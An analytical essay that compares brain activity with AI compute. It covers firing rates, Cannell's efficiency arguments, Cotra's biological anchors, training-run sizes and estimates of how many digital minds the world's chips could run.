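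Other kinds of seizure do raise firing rates. *Mapping Epileptic Activity* describes recordings from people with epilepsy in which neurons at the core of a seizure fired intensely, while neurons less than a millimetre outside it were only slightly more active than usual. In *Human periventricular nodular heterotopia shows several interictal epileptic patterns*, neurons in misplaced clumps of brain tissue fired faster from the start of a seizure until its end, although the researchers had too few cases for statistical tests. These recordings cover tiny areas, so they do not show whether the brain's total number of synaptic events rises.

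Animals also respond little to their surroundings in deep sleep, which is part of non-REM sleep. *Structure of cortical network activity across natural wake and sleep states* reports no significant difference in the firing rates of mouse neurons between waking and non-REM sleep, but *Global sleep homeostasis reflects temporally and spatially integrated local cortical neuronal activity* reports higher rates during waking in every animal and at every recording site. Neurons often fall silent during non-REM sleep, which tends to lower their average firing rate.

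Human recordings are also inconsistent. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* cites one study that found no significant difference in cortical firing between sleep and waking. In another, firing in the hippocampus fell during REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams. The review also reports a much larger drop in cortical firing under the anaesthetic propofol.

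| State | Neurons | Normal or waking rate, spikes per second | Rate in this state | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence seizure | Rat cortex | 4.5 | 3.5 | −22% |
| Absence seizure | Rat thalamus | 13.2 | 9.1 | −31% |
| Non-REM sleep | Mouse cortex, excitatory | 2.2 | 2.0 | −9%, not significant |
| Non-REM sleep | Mouse cortex, inhibitory | 4.9 | 3.9 | −20%, not significant |
| REM sleep | Human hippocampus | 2 | 1.2 | −40% |
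| Propofol anaesthesia | Human cortex | Not given | Not given | More than −80% |

The rows cover different species, brain regions and recording methods, so small differences between them mean little. Sleeping brains may also do useful work, such as strengthening memories, even though the animal cannot respond normally. Still, the table shows no sign of a threshold firing rate that separates brains that work from those that don't.

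The absence seizures are also a problem for a strict version of the wiring objection. A rat has practically the same wiring during a seizure as it had a few seconds earlier, yet it can no longer respond to a tone. A brain's abilities at a given moment therefore depend on the timing of its activity as well as its wiring, and neither a connectome nor an operation count records that timing.

### The same performance from fewer FLOPs

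Performance and operation counts are easier to compare in AI systems, because engineers can measure both. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a level of performance that takes 10²⁴ FLOPs of training today would take about 3.5 × 10²³ a year later and 5.5 × 10²¹ after five years.

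Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later found, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), that the improvement depends heavily on the size of the model. They began with an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient over the same period. Their small-scale experiments and a survey of other research could explain a factor of less than 100. When they allowed for some methods giving larger gains at larger scales, they could account for a factor of 6,930.

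Most of that came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. This changed the network's layout, which is something like its wiring. The benefit grows with the amount of compute, so the better layout does not save a fixed number of FLOPs.

The number of operations needed to run a model of a given ability has fallen as well. *Densing law of LLMs* (2025) compares the test scores of open models with their parameter counts, and estimates that the best performance per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. On that trend, a model with 6.5 billion parameters could match the scores that required 70 billion a year earlier. At two FLOPs per parameter, processing each word or word fragment would take 13 billion FLOPs instead of 140 billion. However, a small model that matches a large one on a test may know much less about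 subjects the test doesn't cover.

Engineers can also shrink a trained network by pruning it, which means removing the weights that matter least. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) set about 60% of the weights of a 175-billion-parameter language model to zero without retraining, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. Pruning in this way reduces the operations a chip performs only if the chip can skip the zeros.

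In distillation, engineers train a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) used this method in *DistilBERT* to make a language model 40% smaller and 60% faster while keeping 97% of its score on a set of language tests.

FLOPs are therefore an unreliable guide to ability even between two computers, where the unit means the same thing. But these savings show only that some operations are unnecessary, since removing too many weights ruins a network.

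### Cannell's case that little is wasted

If engineers can remove more than half of a trained network's weights, perhaps most of the brain's synaptic events are unnecessary too. Cannell thinks this is unlikely because the brain seems close to the physical limits of efficiency. The argument about energy has four steps.

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, each roughly equivalent to a low-precision multiplication and addition.
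2. Synapses represent numbers by the size of a flow of charged particles, which varies randomly. To be as precise as 8-bit arithmetic, each event needs about 100,000 particles. All the events together then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.
3. Sending signals along the brain's wiring takes roughly another 0.1 to 1 watt.
4. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so it uses perhaps ten times the minimum.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the second and third steps. Physics does not require a computer to represent numbers by the size of a flow. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts (an electronvolt is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), whereas Cannell's method requires about 6,000. There is also no minimum energy for moving information, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using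 energy.

How far the brain is from the limit depends greatly on which of these minimums one uses. At 10 watts and 10¹⁵ events per second, each event uses about 60,000 electronvolts. That is ten times Cannell's minimum but nearly 200,000 times the digital minimum.

Cannell replied that the claim was only about conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed to say so more clearly. With that qualification, the brain still compares well with existing hardware. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip needs about 300 watts to perform as many low-precision operations as a brain performs on 10 watts.

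But even perfect energy efficiency would not show that the operations are useful. A chip could use the least possible energy for each multiplication and still only multiply by zero. Cannell's essay treats how suitable the brain's learned algorithms are as a separate question and does not try to answer it directly. In a later discussion, Cannell described the case for the brain's software as "softer and less quantitative" than the case for its hardware.

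Part of that case rests on how quickly people can recognise an object, which takes between a tenth of a second and a second. If each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, the brain has time for only a dozen to a hundred stages, which leaves little room for unnecessary ones. But this limits the number of successive stages, not the number of neurons active in each, so a brain could finish in twelve stages and still use ten times as many synaptic events as it needed.

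Cannell also points out that artificial networks trained on natural images learn to detect edges much as the visual cortex does. Evolution and engineering seem to have produced similar solutions, which would be surprising if the brain's were a poor one. This is reasonable evidence about early vision, but critics objected that it shows little about reasoning. Cannell accepts that brains are probably very inefficient at some recently invented tasks, such as multiplying large numbers.

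Evolution provides another reason to doubt that most synaptic events are useless. Fiez and Stoodley argue that the cerebellum uses so much space and energy that it must bring some advantage, even though people can live without it. The same reasoning applies to spikes, because a mutation that halved the brain's energy use without harming the animal should spread, especially where food is scarce.

This suggests that most activity is useful for something, but there may be more efficient ways to achieve the same result. Evolution can only select among the mutations that occur, so it may never reach a much better design. Some activity may also be useful only for learning or as a reserve against injury, and a machine might not need it to perform an adult's tasks.

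### Synaptic events and gas particles

In the debate that followed Cannell's essay, one critic objected to comparing synaptic events with FLOP/s at all, because a computer's FLOP/s rating describes what the whole machine can do for its user. If a computer can do a million multiplications per second, anyone can give it a million pairs of numbers and get the products back a second later, but nobody can use a brain's 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second this way.

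The critic compared the brain to a container of gas. Suppose a computer would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to simulate the movements of the gas particles in real time, and no faster method exists. It would be absurd to conclude that the gas itself performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Likewise, the amount of arithmetic needed to simulate a brain does not measure how much arithmetic the brain does.

Cannell answered that the same could be said of a graphics chip or a pile of rocks. Treating any object as a computer means matching its physical states to steps in a calculation. Cannell argued that there is good evidence for such a match in the brain, because synapses function much like the weights in an artificial network.

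The critic also doubted that all the synaptic events contribute to thought, and expected that one could remove many neurons without changing the result. Cannell replied that the same is true of a student's first AI experiment on a graphics chip. The network may be far larger than necessary, and the chip may spend much of its time multiplying by zero, but people still rate the chip by its FLOP/s. An Nvidia A100 can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second whether the program it runs is good or bad. In Cannell's view, how well a chip or a brain uses its operations depends on its software.

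The gas comparison correctly distinguishes simulating something from doing the same computation. It is less convincing as a description of the brain, because a brain uses synaptic events to turn what it senses into what it does. When researchers activate particular neurons in a fly, it extends its proboscis. The movements of a gas's particles don't help it perform any comparable task.

Cannell's comparison with a chip also has a weakness, because it sets the A100's maximum rated speed against an estimate of the brain's actual activity, 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. The number of operations that the student's experiment actually performs would be a closer equivalent. However, Lennie's energy figures suggest that a brain could not sustain a much higher average firing rate, so its usual activity may be close to its maximum.

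Brains are also much harder to reprogram. The critic noted that programmers can make a chip multiply any numbers they need. Cannell responded that a brain can grow and shrink its synapses, whereas a chip cannot alter its circuits. Both points are true, but a chip can switch to an unrelated program in seconds, while a person may need years to learn a new skill.

By the end of the exchange, Cannell and the critic disagreed mostly about how efficient the brain's software is, which counting synaptic events cannot settle. The critic said nobody had shown that human thought requires 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. Cannell agreed that the number required depends on the brain's software, but thought the success of brain-inspired AI made it unlikely that this software is very inefficient.

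### When a count is a fair comparison

Even if ability depends mostly on wiring, an operation count may still be a fair way to compare systems if the useful work from each operation doesn't vary too much between them.

If system A performs ten times as many operations per second as system B, and their efficiencies differ by at most a factor of two, A does at least five times as much useful work. If their efficiencies could differ by a factor of 10,000 in either direction, A might do anywhere from a thousandth as much useful work as B to 100,000 times as much. The wiring objection therefore depends on the further assumption that efficiency varies more than the operation counts do.

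Among networks of similar design, ability often rises with the number of operations, but much more slowly than in direct proportion. If engineers train several sizes of the same kind of network with the same methods and plenty of data, the ones that use more operations usually perform better. Cannell describes the relationship as a power law, in which the error falls in proportion to some power of the training compute. If the error is proportional to C^−0.05, for example, where C is the compute, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 11%.

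Among animals with similar brains, ability may also increase with the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report that humans have many more neurons than other primates in both the cortex and the cerebellum. Neuron counts are misleading in comparisons with elephants, whose neurons are larger and are distributed differently between the cortex and the cerebellum.

Even when two systems work differently, a count of operations can still show how much computation would be enough with the right software, which is how Carlsmith uses it. This holds even if some of the brain's activity is wasted. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to copy every synaptic event, it is still enough when nine-tenths of those events are unnecessary, although 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would then be enough too.

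A count of operations cannot rank a brain against a computer, because the number of synaptic events equivalent to one FLOP changes with the task. A person might take a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, that is 6 × 10¹⁵ events for a calculation that a chip can do in one operation. The same ratio would make no sense for a task such as following a conversation in a noisy room.

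## Does the comparison change for training?

Where a network's wiring came from doesn't matter for running it, but it does matter for training it. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs it takes to get from an untrained network to a trained one, so it depends on how much useful wiring the network has at the start. The split between innate and learned wiring is therefore more important here than in any other comparison of brains with computers. One childhood is a reasonable guide to training compute if people learn nearly everything they can do, but it may account for only a tiny part of the total if most of their abilities come from wiring that evolved.

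### The FLOPs in an upbringing

A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds. If the brain's work is worth 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, an upbringing comes to

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOPs

Carlsmith's full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The choice of age matters much less. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes remarks that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, but ending the count at age 15 only halves the total.

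This calculation counts everything a brain does while growing up as training, including much activity that involves no learning. It also leaves out whatever it took to produce the wiring a baby already has.

Innate wiring can save a lot of training. The compute needed to train a network is roughly the number of FLOPs per example times the number of examples, and a learner with suitable restrictions needs fewer examples. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A learner that can only fit straight lines will predict 10. One that can fit any polynomial of degree four could just as well predict 42 and needs more data to narrow down the answer.

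Suppose inherited wiring lets a child learn something from a thousandth of the examples that a network without that wiring would need. If each example takes the same amount of computation, training the network takes a thousand times as many FLOPs as the child's learning does. But after training, the network might need the same FLOP/s to run as the child's brain.

### Is evolution part of the training?

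Zador thinks the comparison changes for training, because training a network has to do the work of both evolution, which he calls the outer loop, and learning, the inner loop. The 10²⁴ FLOPs of a childhood don't include the outer loop, which drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

Engineers may not need to use as much computation as evolution did. Zador expects artificial evolution to be much faster than natural evolution. Natural selection can change wiring only indirectly, through the genome, while gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error.

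Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the source code of a machine-learning program. The code sets a network's layout and learning rule but does not contain the trained weights. People write the code, so on this view evolution corresponds to research and programming, and a training run corresponds to a single lifetime.

| In biology | Counterpart for Zador | Counterpart for Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
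| Evolution | Part of training | Engineers writing and improving the program |
| Learning within a lifetime | The rest of training | The whole training run |
| Adult brain | Trained network | Trained network |

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, which fits the comparison with source code. But something short can still take a lot of computation to find. A ten-digit combination takes only about 33 bits to write down, yet someone guessing at random may need billions of attempts to find it. The genome's small size therefore doesn't limit how much computation was needed to find it.

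For training, the comparison depends on whether engineers can find rules as good as evolution's with less computation. They have sometimes done so by copying biology, as with convolutional networks, whose layout was inspired by the visual system. They may also not need everything evolution produced. An AI system that does physics does not need a mouse's instinct for burrowing, though it may need something like the innate structure that helps children learn.

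AI companies also have an outer loop. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they use a lot of computing power on experiments to find the best training recipe. An estimate for the final training run excludes those experiments, much as the figure for an upbringing excludes evolution.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used several such comparisons to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how many FLOPs training such AI would take with 2020 methods. Each comparison, or "anchor", is a different guess about which biological quantity is the right guide to that number.

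| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human upbringing, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's FLOP/s, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
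| Genome | The brain's FLOP/s, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all these figures are much too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a roundworm. If neurons have existed for 600 million years, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP works out at 5,000 FLOP/s per animal. That is a little less than one FLOP per second for each of a roundworm's 7,000 synapses. The total covers only nervous systems, and rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' surroundings.

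The neural network anchors, which have most of the weight, estimate how much data it would take to train a network that needs as many FLOP/s as a brain. These anchors do not correspond to any biological process. The amount of training data depends on the "horizon", which is roughly how much data is needed to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. The horizon might be one sentence for a network that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, or months of experience for one that manages long projects. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

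The genome anchor has under a billion parameters, but each data point is assumed to take years, because finding out how good a genome is takes much of a lifetime. Byrnes doubts that this anchor is useful, because if the genome is like source code, engineers write its counterpart by hand instead of training it.

### Why a lifetime became 10²⁸

Cotra's lifetime anchor is 10,000 times larger than the simple figure of 10²⁴. Most of the difference comes from a factor of about 1,000 for the inefficiency of artificial learners. Cotra included this factor partly because many AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and partly because human technology tends to use much more energy than its natural counterparts.

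Byrnes objects that the argument from energy counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need. At 5 × 10⁹ FLOPs per joule, that computer would use 200 kilowatts, compared with a brain's 20 watts. It would make no sense to multiply the 200 kilowatts by another thousand because machines are generally inefficient.

Byrnes thinks the factor could even be below one. Simulating a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm takes a fair amount of arithmetic, but a program can produce the same rhythm with the formula y = sin(ωt + φ).

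These are good replies to the argument from energy, but they answer the argument from data only if engineers discover a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument. If a network needs a thousand times as many examples as a child, training it takes more computation on any chip. Part of Cotra's factor may therefore reflect innate wiring that the network lacks.

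The size of the data gap depends on whether it is measured in words or bits. The largest language models are trained on at least 10,000 times as many words as a person reads. But Cannell estimates that the human senses deliver about 10¹⁶ bits by the age of 30, mostly through the eyes, while a model's 10¹³ words, at ten bits each, come to 10¹⁴ bits. Much of what people see is repetitive, so neither comparison shows how efficiently they learn.

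The final increase, from about 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, came from an argument about company budgets. A run of 10²⁴ FLOPs would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and several companies could have afforded one a hundred times larger. If a run of that size were enough for transformative AI, Cotra reasoned, someone would probably have built it. Byrnes replies that nobody could have run the algorithm before it was discovered.

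### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects all the anchors. In his dialogue about forecasts from biology, he argues that Moravec's forecast and Cotra's report make the same mistake. He thinks brains, evolution and AI developers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount another will need.

He recalls that in the 2000s he rejected an evolutionary total of about 10⁴³ operations. It seemed absurdly high to him because it was the computation needed to produce a mind without knowing how to design one. Engineers would learn something about design, so any error was very likely to be an overestimate. He makes the same complaint about treating the estimate for a brain-sized network trained with today's methods as the middle of a range.

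Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two or three years. Yudkowsky doubts that new knowledge reduces compute requirements so steadily. At Cotra's rate, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which beat leading professionals a decade later. He considers this implausible because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers.

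An anchor can still give a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI notes that training a single enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI. If that would work, the date when someone can afford the training run is a "soft upper bound", because a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. This use of the anchors withstands much of Yudkowsky's criticism, but it requires confidence that the chosen amount of compute would be enough.

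According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky also reluctantly suggested that the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. On the figures above, that is from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOPs, a range far too wide to predict a date.

Cotra's median date was about 2050, which now looks late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander discusses John Crox's comparison of the forecast's assumptions with later data. Cotra's forecast and a similar model by Tom Davidson assumed that effective compute (the compute available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold. Over five years, the assumed rate gives about 600-fold growth, while Epoch's gives about 140,000-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress. With the newer figures,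 Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

Alexander found that the forecast hardly changed when he dropped every biological anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Yudkowsky was right that its date was too late and that progress in knowledge was a weak point. But Alexander sees no sign so far of a change in methods large enough to make compute a useless measure. It is still unknown which anchor is closest, because nobody has built an AI system that meets Cotra's definition.

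### Does total training compute predict ability?

Cannell has a bolder proposal, that one number largely explains the relative abilities of both brains and machines. He calls it cumulative optimization power and defines it as

P = C × T

where C is the number of operations in each cycle and T is the number of cycles during training. For a brain, C is about the number of synapses, and Cannell assumes 100 cycles per second until the animal matures. A honey bee has 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10⁶ seconds, so its total is 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁷.

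| Brain or AI system | Cannell's estimate of P |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell's list puts the animals in a plausible order, but ranking them by number of synapses would give roughly the same order, so the list does not show that training compute is the cause. It is also hard to say whether an image classifier is cleverer than a bee.

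How the machines rank against people depends on a debatable conversion from synaptic events to FLOPs. At about one spike per second, the brain has about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, or one for every hundred operations it is assumed to perform. Cannell argues that today's AI hardware might need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to match this. If we count only the synaptic events, the human total falls to about 10²³, and GPT-3 ranks above people.

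The experiments on wiring also count against a strict version of the model. In the language tests by Cho and colleagues, networks with a fly's wiring clearly beat rewired networks that used practically the same training compute. Cannell's claim allows for such a difference because it applies only to "sufficiently flexible and efficient" networks and learning methods. But this condition then has to account for everything that better wiring contributes.

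Innate abilities are a harder case. A roundworm's wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next, so most of the 10¹¹ operations in its total run circuits that already exist and are not training in any useful sense. Likewise, the digit classifiers that Shuvaev and colleagues generated from a compressed "genome" needed no training of their own. The computation behind the classifiers' ability went into finding the "genome", and a lifetime total would leave that computation out.

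Cannell agrees that evolution contributes more than learning in the smallest brains, but he thinks it matters much less in large ones, because a genome holds so little information and evolution is slow. By age 30, a person has lived through about 10¹¹ of his cycles, which he puts in the same range as the number of generations since our single-celled ancestors. He also argues that the human line had too little time to evolve a fundamentally new kind of brain, so people are clever mainly because they have a large primate brain and a long childhood. This is a reasonable argument about the difference between humans and other primates, but it does not show how much computation it would take to find the primate design they share.

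Cannell argues that pilot whales have not overtaken people because they mature faster and because the open ocean offers less to learn from and few chances to use tools. He also thinks language made humans exceptional by letting each person learn from what earlier generations had discovered. A student can learn in a few years what took physicists centuries to work out. The training compute of a single brain does not account for the richness of its environment or the work of earlier generations.

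The model is more useful for very large differences. P rises by a factor of 10¹⁴ from the roundworm to a person, so even if better wiring were equivalent to a thousandfold increase in P, it would not change the general order. For two systems whose P values are within a factor of ten of each other, the model is little help in judging which is more capable.

### The largest training runs so far

Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to take more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Developers often keep such figures private, but some outside observers speculate that the largest models of 2026 took around 10²⁷.

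Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the central estimate for a human upbringing, and five times the top of Carlsmith's range. It took a twentieth of Cotra's lifetime anchor. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a training run would reach the lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOPs about two years after Grok 4. Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4.

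More training compute has not reliably produced a better model at this scale. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, less than a third as much as Grok 4. Yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than Claude Opus 4 or OpenAI's GPT-5. A threefold difference in compute is too small to refute Cannell's model, but it shows how much differences in method can still matter under that model.

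The best models have continued to improve. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the top score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The evaluation group METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

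METR's figure is for tasks that a model completes only half the time. The tasks are also mostly in software, so they do not test the everyday physical skills that Zador listed in 2019 as beyond any machine, such as building a nest or loading a dishwasher. AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, although the compute used to train it passed that of a human upbringing years ago. Google's PaLM had used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by 2022.

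With existing methods, 10²⁴ FLOPs was not enough for transformative AI. This may be because a network has to learn much of what evolution gave people, or because its learning algorithm is worse than the brain's. Language models also learn about far more subjects than any one person does, which takes extra compute. The totals alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Counting only one upbringing may also be too low for exceptional skills. Most children who study Go full-time never become champions, and nobody can reliably pick the future champion in advance. If one in 10,000 succeeds, producing a champion takes 10,000 upbringings, or 10²⁸ FLOPs using the central figure. This overstates the compute people need to learn Go, since the other 9,999 also learn many useful things besides Go.

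## What follows for counting digital minds and weighing their interests?

Developers train a network once, but they can then run as many copies of it as their chips allow. Some researchers have used the estimated FLOP/s of a brain to work out how many minds the world's computers could run at once. The method is a simple division:

minds = total FLOP/s × share used for minds ÷ FLOP/s per mind

Shiller counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in complicated surroundings, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. The system doesn't need to have all five or be conscious. Shiller chose traits that people can observe because it is much harder to tell which systems have experiences.

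### From chips to minds

Shiller estimates from Nvidia's sales that the AI chips the world now produces each year have a combined peak speed of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. In the middle scenario of five, the total in use grows to 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP/s by 2030 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ by 2050. The share that will run digital minds is a guess, and Shiller considers values from 0.001% to 10% but finds 0.001% to 0.1% most plausible.

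For the needs of one mind, Shiller's first benchmark is Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If 0.01% of computing power goes to digital minds in 2030, the result is

6.2 × 10²³ × 0.0001 ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 62,000 minds

By 2050, the same share would support about 3 million. Across all five scenarios and the full range of shares, the estimate for 2030 runs from 780 to 106 million.

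Shiller's main results table, however, gives 44 million for 2030 with the same scenario and share, because it uses a small language model, Llama-2 7B, as the benchmark instead of the brain. The model has 7 billion parameters and uses about two FLOPs per parameter for each word fragment. Shiller treats 100 fragments as one second of a mind's activity, which takes 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs. The argument for this benchmark is that future AI systems probably won't copy biology, and that even small language models can already do many things no nonhuman animal can.

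| Benchmark | FLOP/s per mind | Minds in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | 10¹⁵ | 62,000 |
| Parts of the human brain needed for a mind | 10¹⁴ | 620,000 |
| Llama-3 405B, a large language model | 8 × 10¹³ | 760,000 |
| Mouse brain | 10¹² | 62 million |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10¹² | 44 million |

Two of these figures differ from those in Shiller's list of benchmarks. The list has 8 × 10¹⁴ for Llama-3 405B, but two FLOPs per parameter, multiplied by 405 billion parameters and 100 fragments, comes to 8 × 10¹³. The list also has 7 × 10¹³ for a mouse. The text's figure is 10¹², which is the human figure divided by 1,000, because a mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons.

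The second row assumes that a mind could do without much of the brain, including the cerebellum. Leaving out the cerebellum may save less computation than it seems, because its share of the brain's synaptic events is much smaller than its share of the neurons.

All these figures are for minds active at the same moment. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so if usage were spread evenly through the week, the computing power needed to run one friend at a time could serve 28. A separate forecast, based on what people might want digital minds for, has a median of 4.8 million minds in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. If each were also active for about six hours a week, running them would take about 0.03% of the world's AI computing power in 2030 and 0.15% in 2050, even at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. This supports Shiller's conclusion that computing power is unlikely to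 limit their number.

Shiller calls the results highly speculative and warns that FLOPs are an imperfect unit. For example, Nvidia's B200 chip is rated at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for 4-bit numbers, so the choice of precision can change a count fourfold. Peak speeds also overstate what chips achieve in practice. Shiller thinks other uncertainties matter more, and some do have much larger effects. The choice between a brain and Llama-2 7B changes the count by a factor of about 700, and the range of possible shares changes it by a factor of 10,000.

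### The same computers, ten times as many brains

Sharma divides by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain instead of 10¹⁵. If humanity spent all the energy it now uses on AI computing, Sharma calculates, it could sustain about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The number of brain-equivalents would then be

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 billion

With Shiller's benchmark, it would be

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 20 billion

The first figure is about one brain-equivalent for every four people alive, and the second is about 2.5 per person. Both benchmarks are within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which would allow between 200 million and 2 trillion brain-equivalents.

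Sharma chose 10¹⁶ as a middle value from published estimates and says that the resulting counts could be ten times too high or too low. The counts are also easy to misstate. Sharma estimates that the computing power available for AI in 2024 equaled between 180,000 and 1.1 million brain-equivalents, but later writes that the world already has tens of millions.

Sharma describes a future civilisation with 10 billion brain-equivalents and 10 billion people as having "roughly one digital mind per inhabitant", although Sharma does not intend these totals as numbers of minds. The slip is easy to make because "a brain-equivalent" sounds like a thing that thinks.

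### What the division leaves out

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, a data centre running at 10²¹ FLOP/s has the computing power of a million brains, whether its chips are simulating brains or forecasting the weather. Computing power limits how many systems of a given kind can run at once, but it does not show that any program now running is a system of that kind.

Shiller's formula deals with this through a single number, the share of computing power used for digital minds. That number has to account for everything that, according to the wiring objection, an operation count leaves out, such as whether a program has goals or a stable personality. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to calculate capacity, but it cannot show whether a particular program should count toward the share.

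Shiller's view of today's language models is close to the wiring objection. These models lack agency and consistency over time, and Shiller suspects this is mainly because of their training and design, not a shortage of computation. They may be "performing the wrong calculations". If so, giving them more FLOP/s without changing what they compute would not make them minds.

The ceiling could also be higher, because the same computers could run more minds if some need less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

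Memory limits could instead lower the number. The 2026 accelerator on Sharma's list is fast enough for 50 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, but it cannot store one brain's wiring. Copies of the same network can share one stored set of weights, but minds whose weights had changed through different experiences would each need their own. Storing 50 brains' worth of synapses would take at least 10,000 of the largest memories in Olin-Ammentorp's survey.

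Sharing weights also makes it unclear what to count. One model on one group of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller counts a hundred minds, because that is how it looks to users, but someone who counted trained networks would count only one.

### Neuron counts as a measure of moral weight

These estimates count every mind equally, though a mouse-sized mind may not matter as much as a human-sized one. Researchers who compare the welfare of different animals face the same problem. They use "moral weight" to mean how much a change in one individual's welfare should count compared with the same change in another's. Some have proposed the number of neurons as a rough guide to moral weight. Shriver examined this proposal in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

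Humans have about 390 times as many neurons as chickens, so on the simplest version, a unit of human welfare counts 390 times as much. Suppose a policy could raise the welfare of either 10 people or 5,000 chickens by two points each. The people would gain 20 points, and the chickens would gain 10,000, or about 26 after dividing by 390. (Shriver's report gives about 13 and concludes that the people should come first, but the correct product favours the chickens.)

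The best practical argument for weighing animals' interests by neuron count is that the alternative is often to give animals no weight at all. Scientists can measure neuron counts, which roughly match both animals' mental abilities and most people's moral intuitions. The economists Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears compare them to consumption as a measure of human well-being, which is crude but useful.

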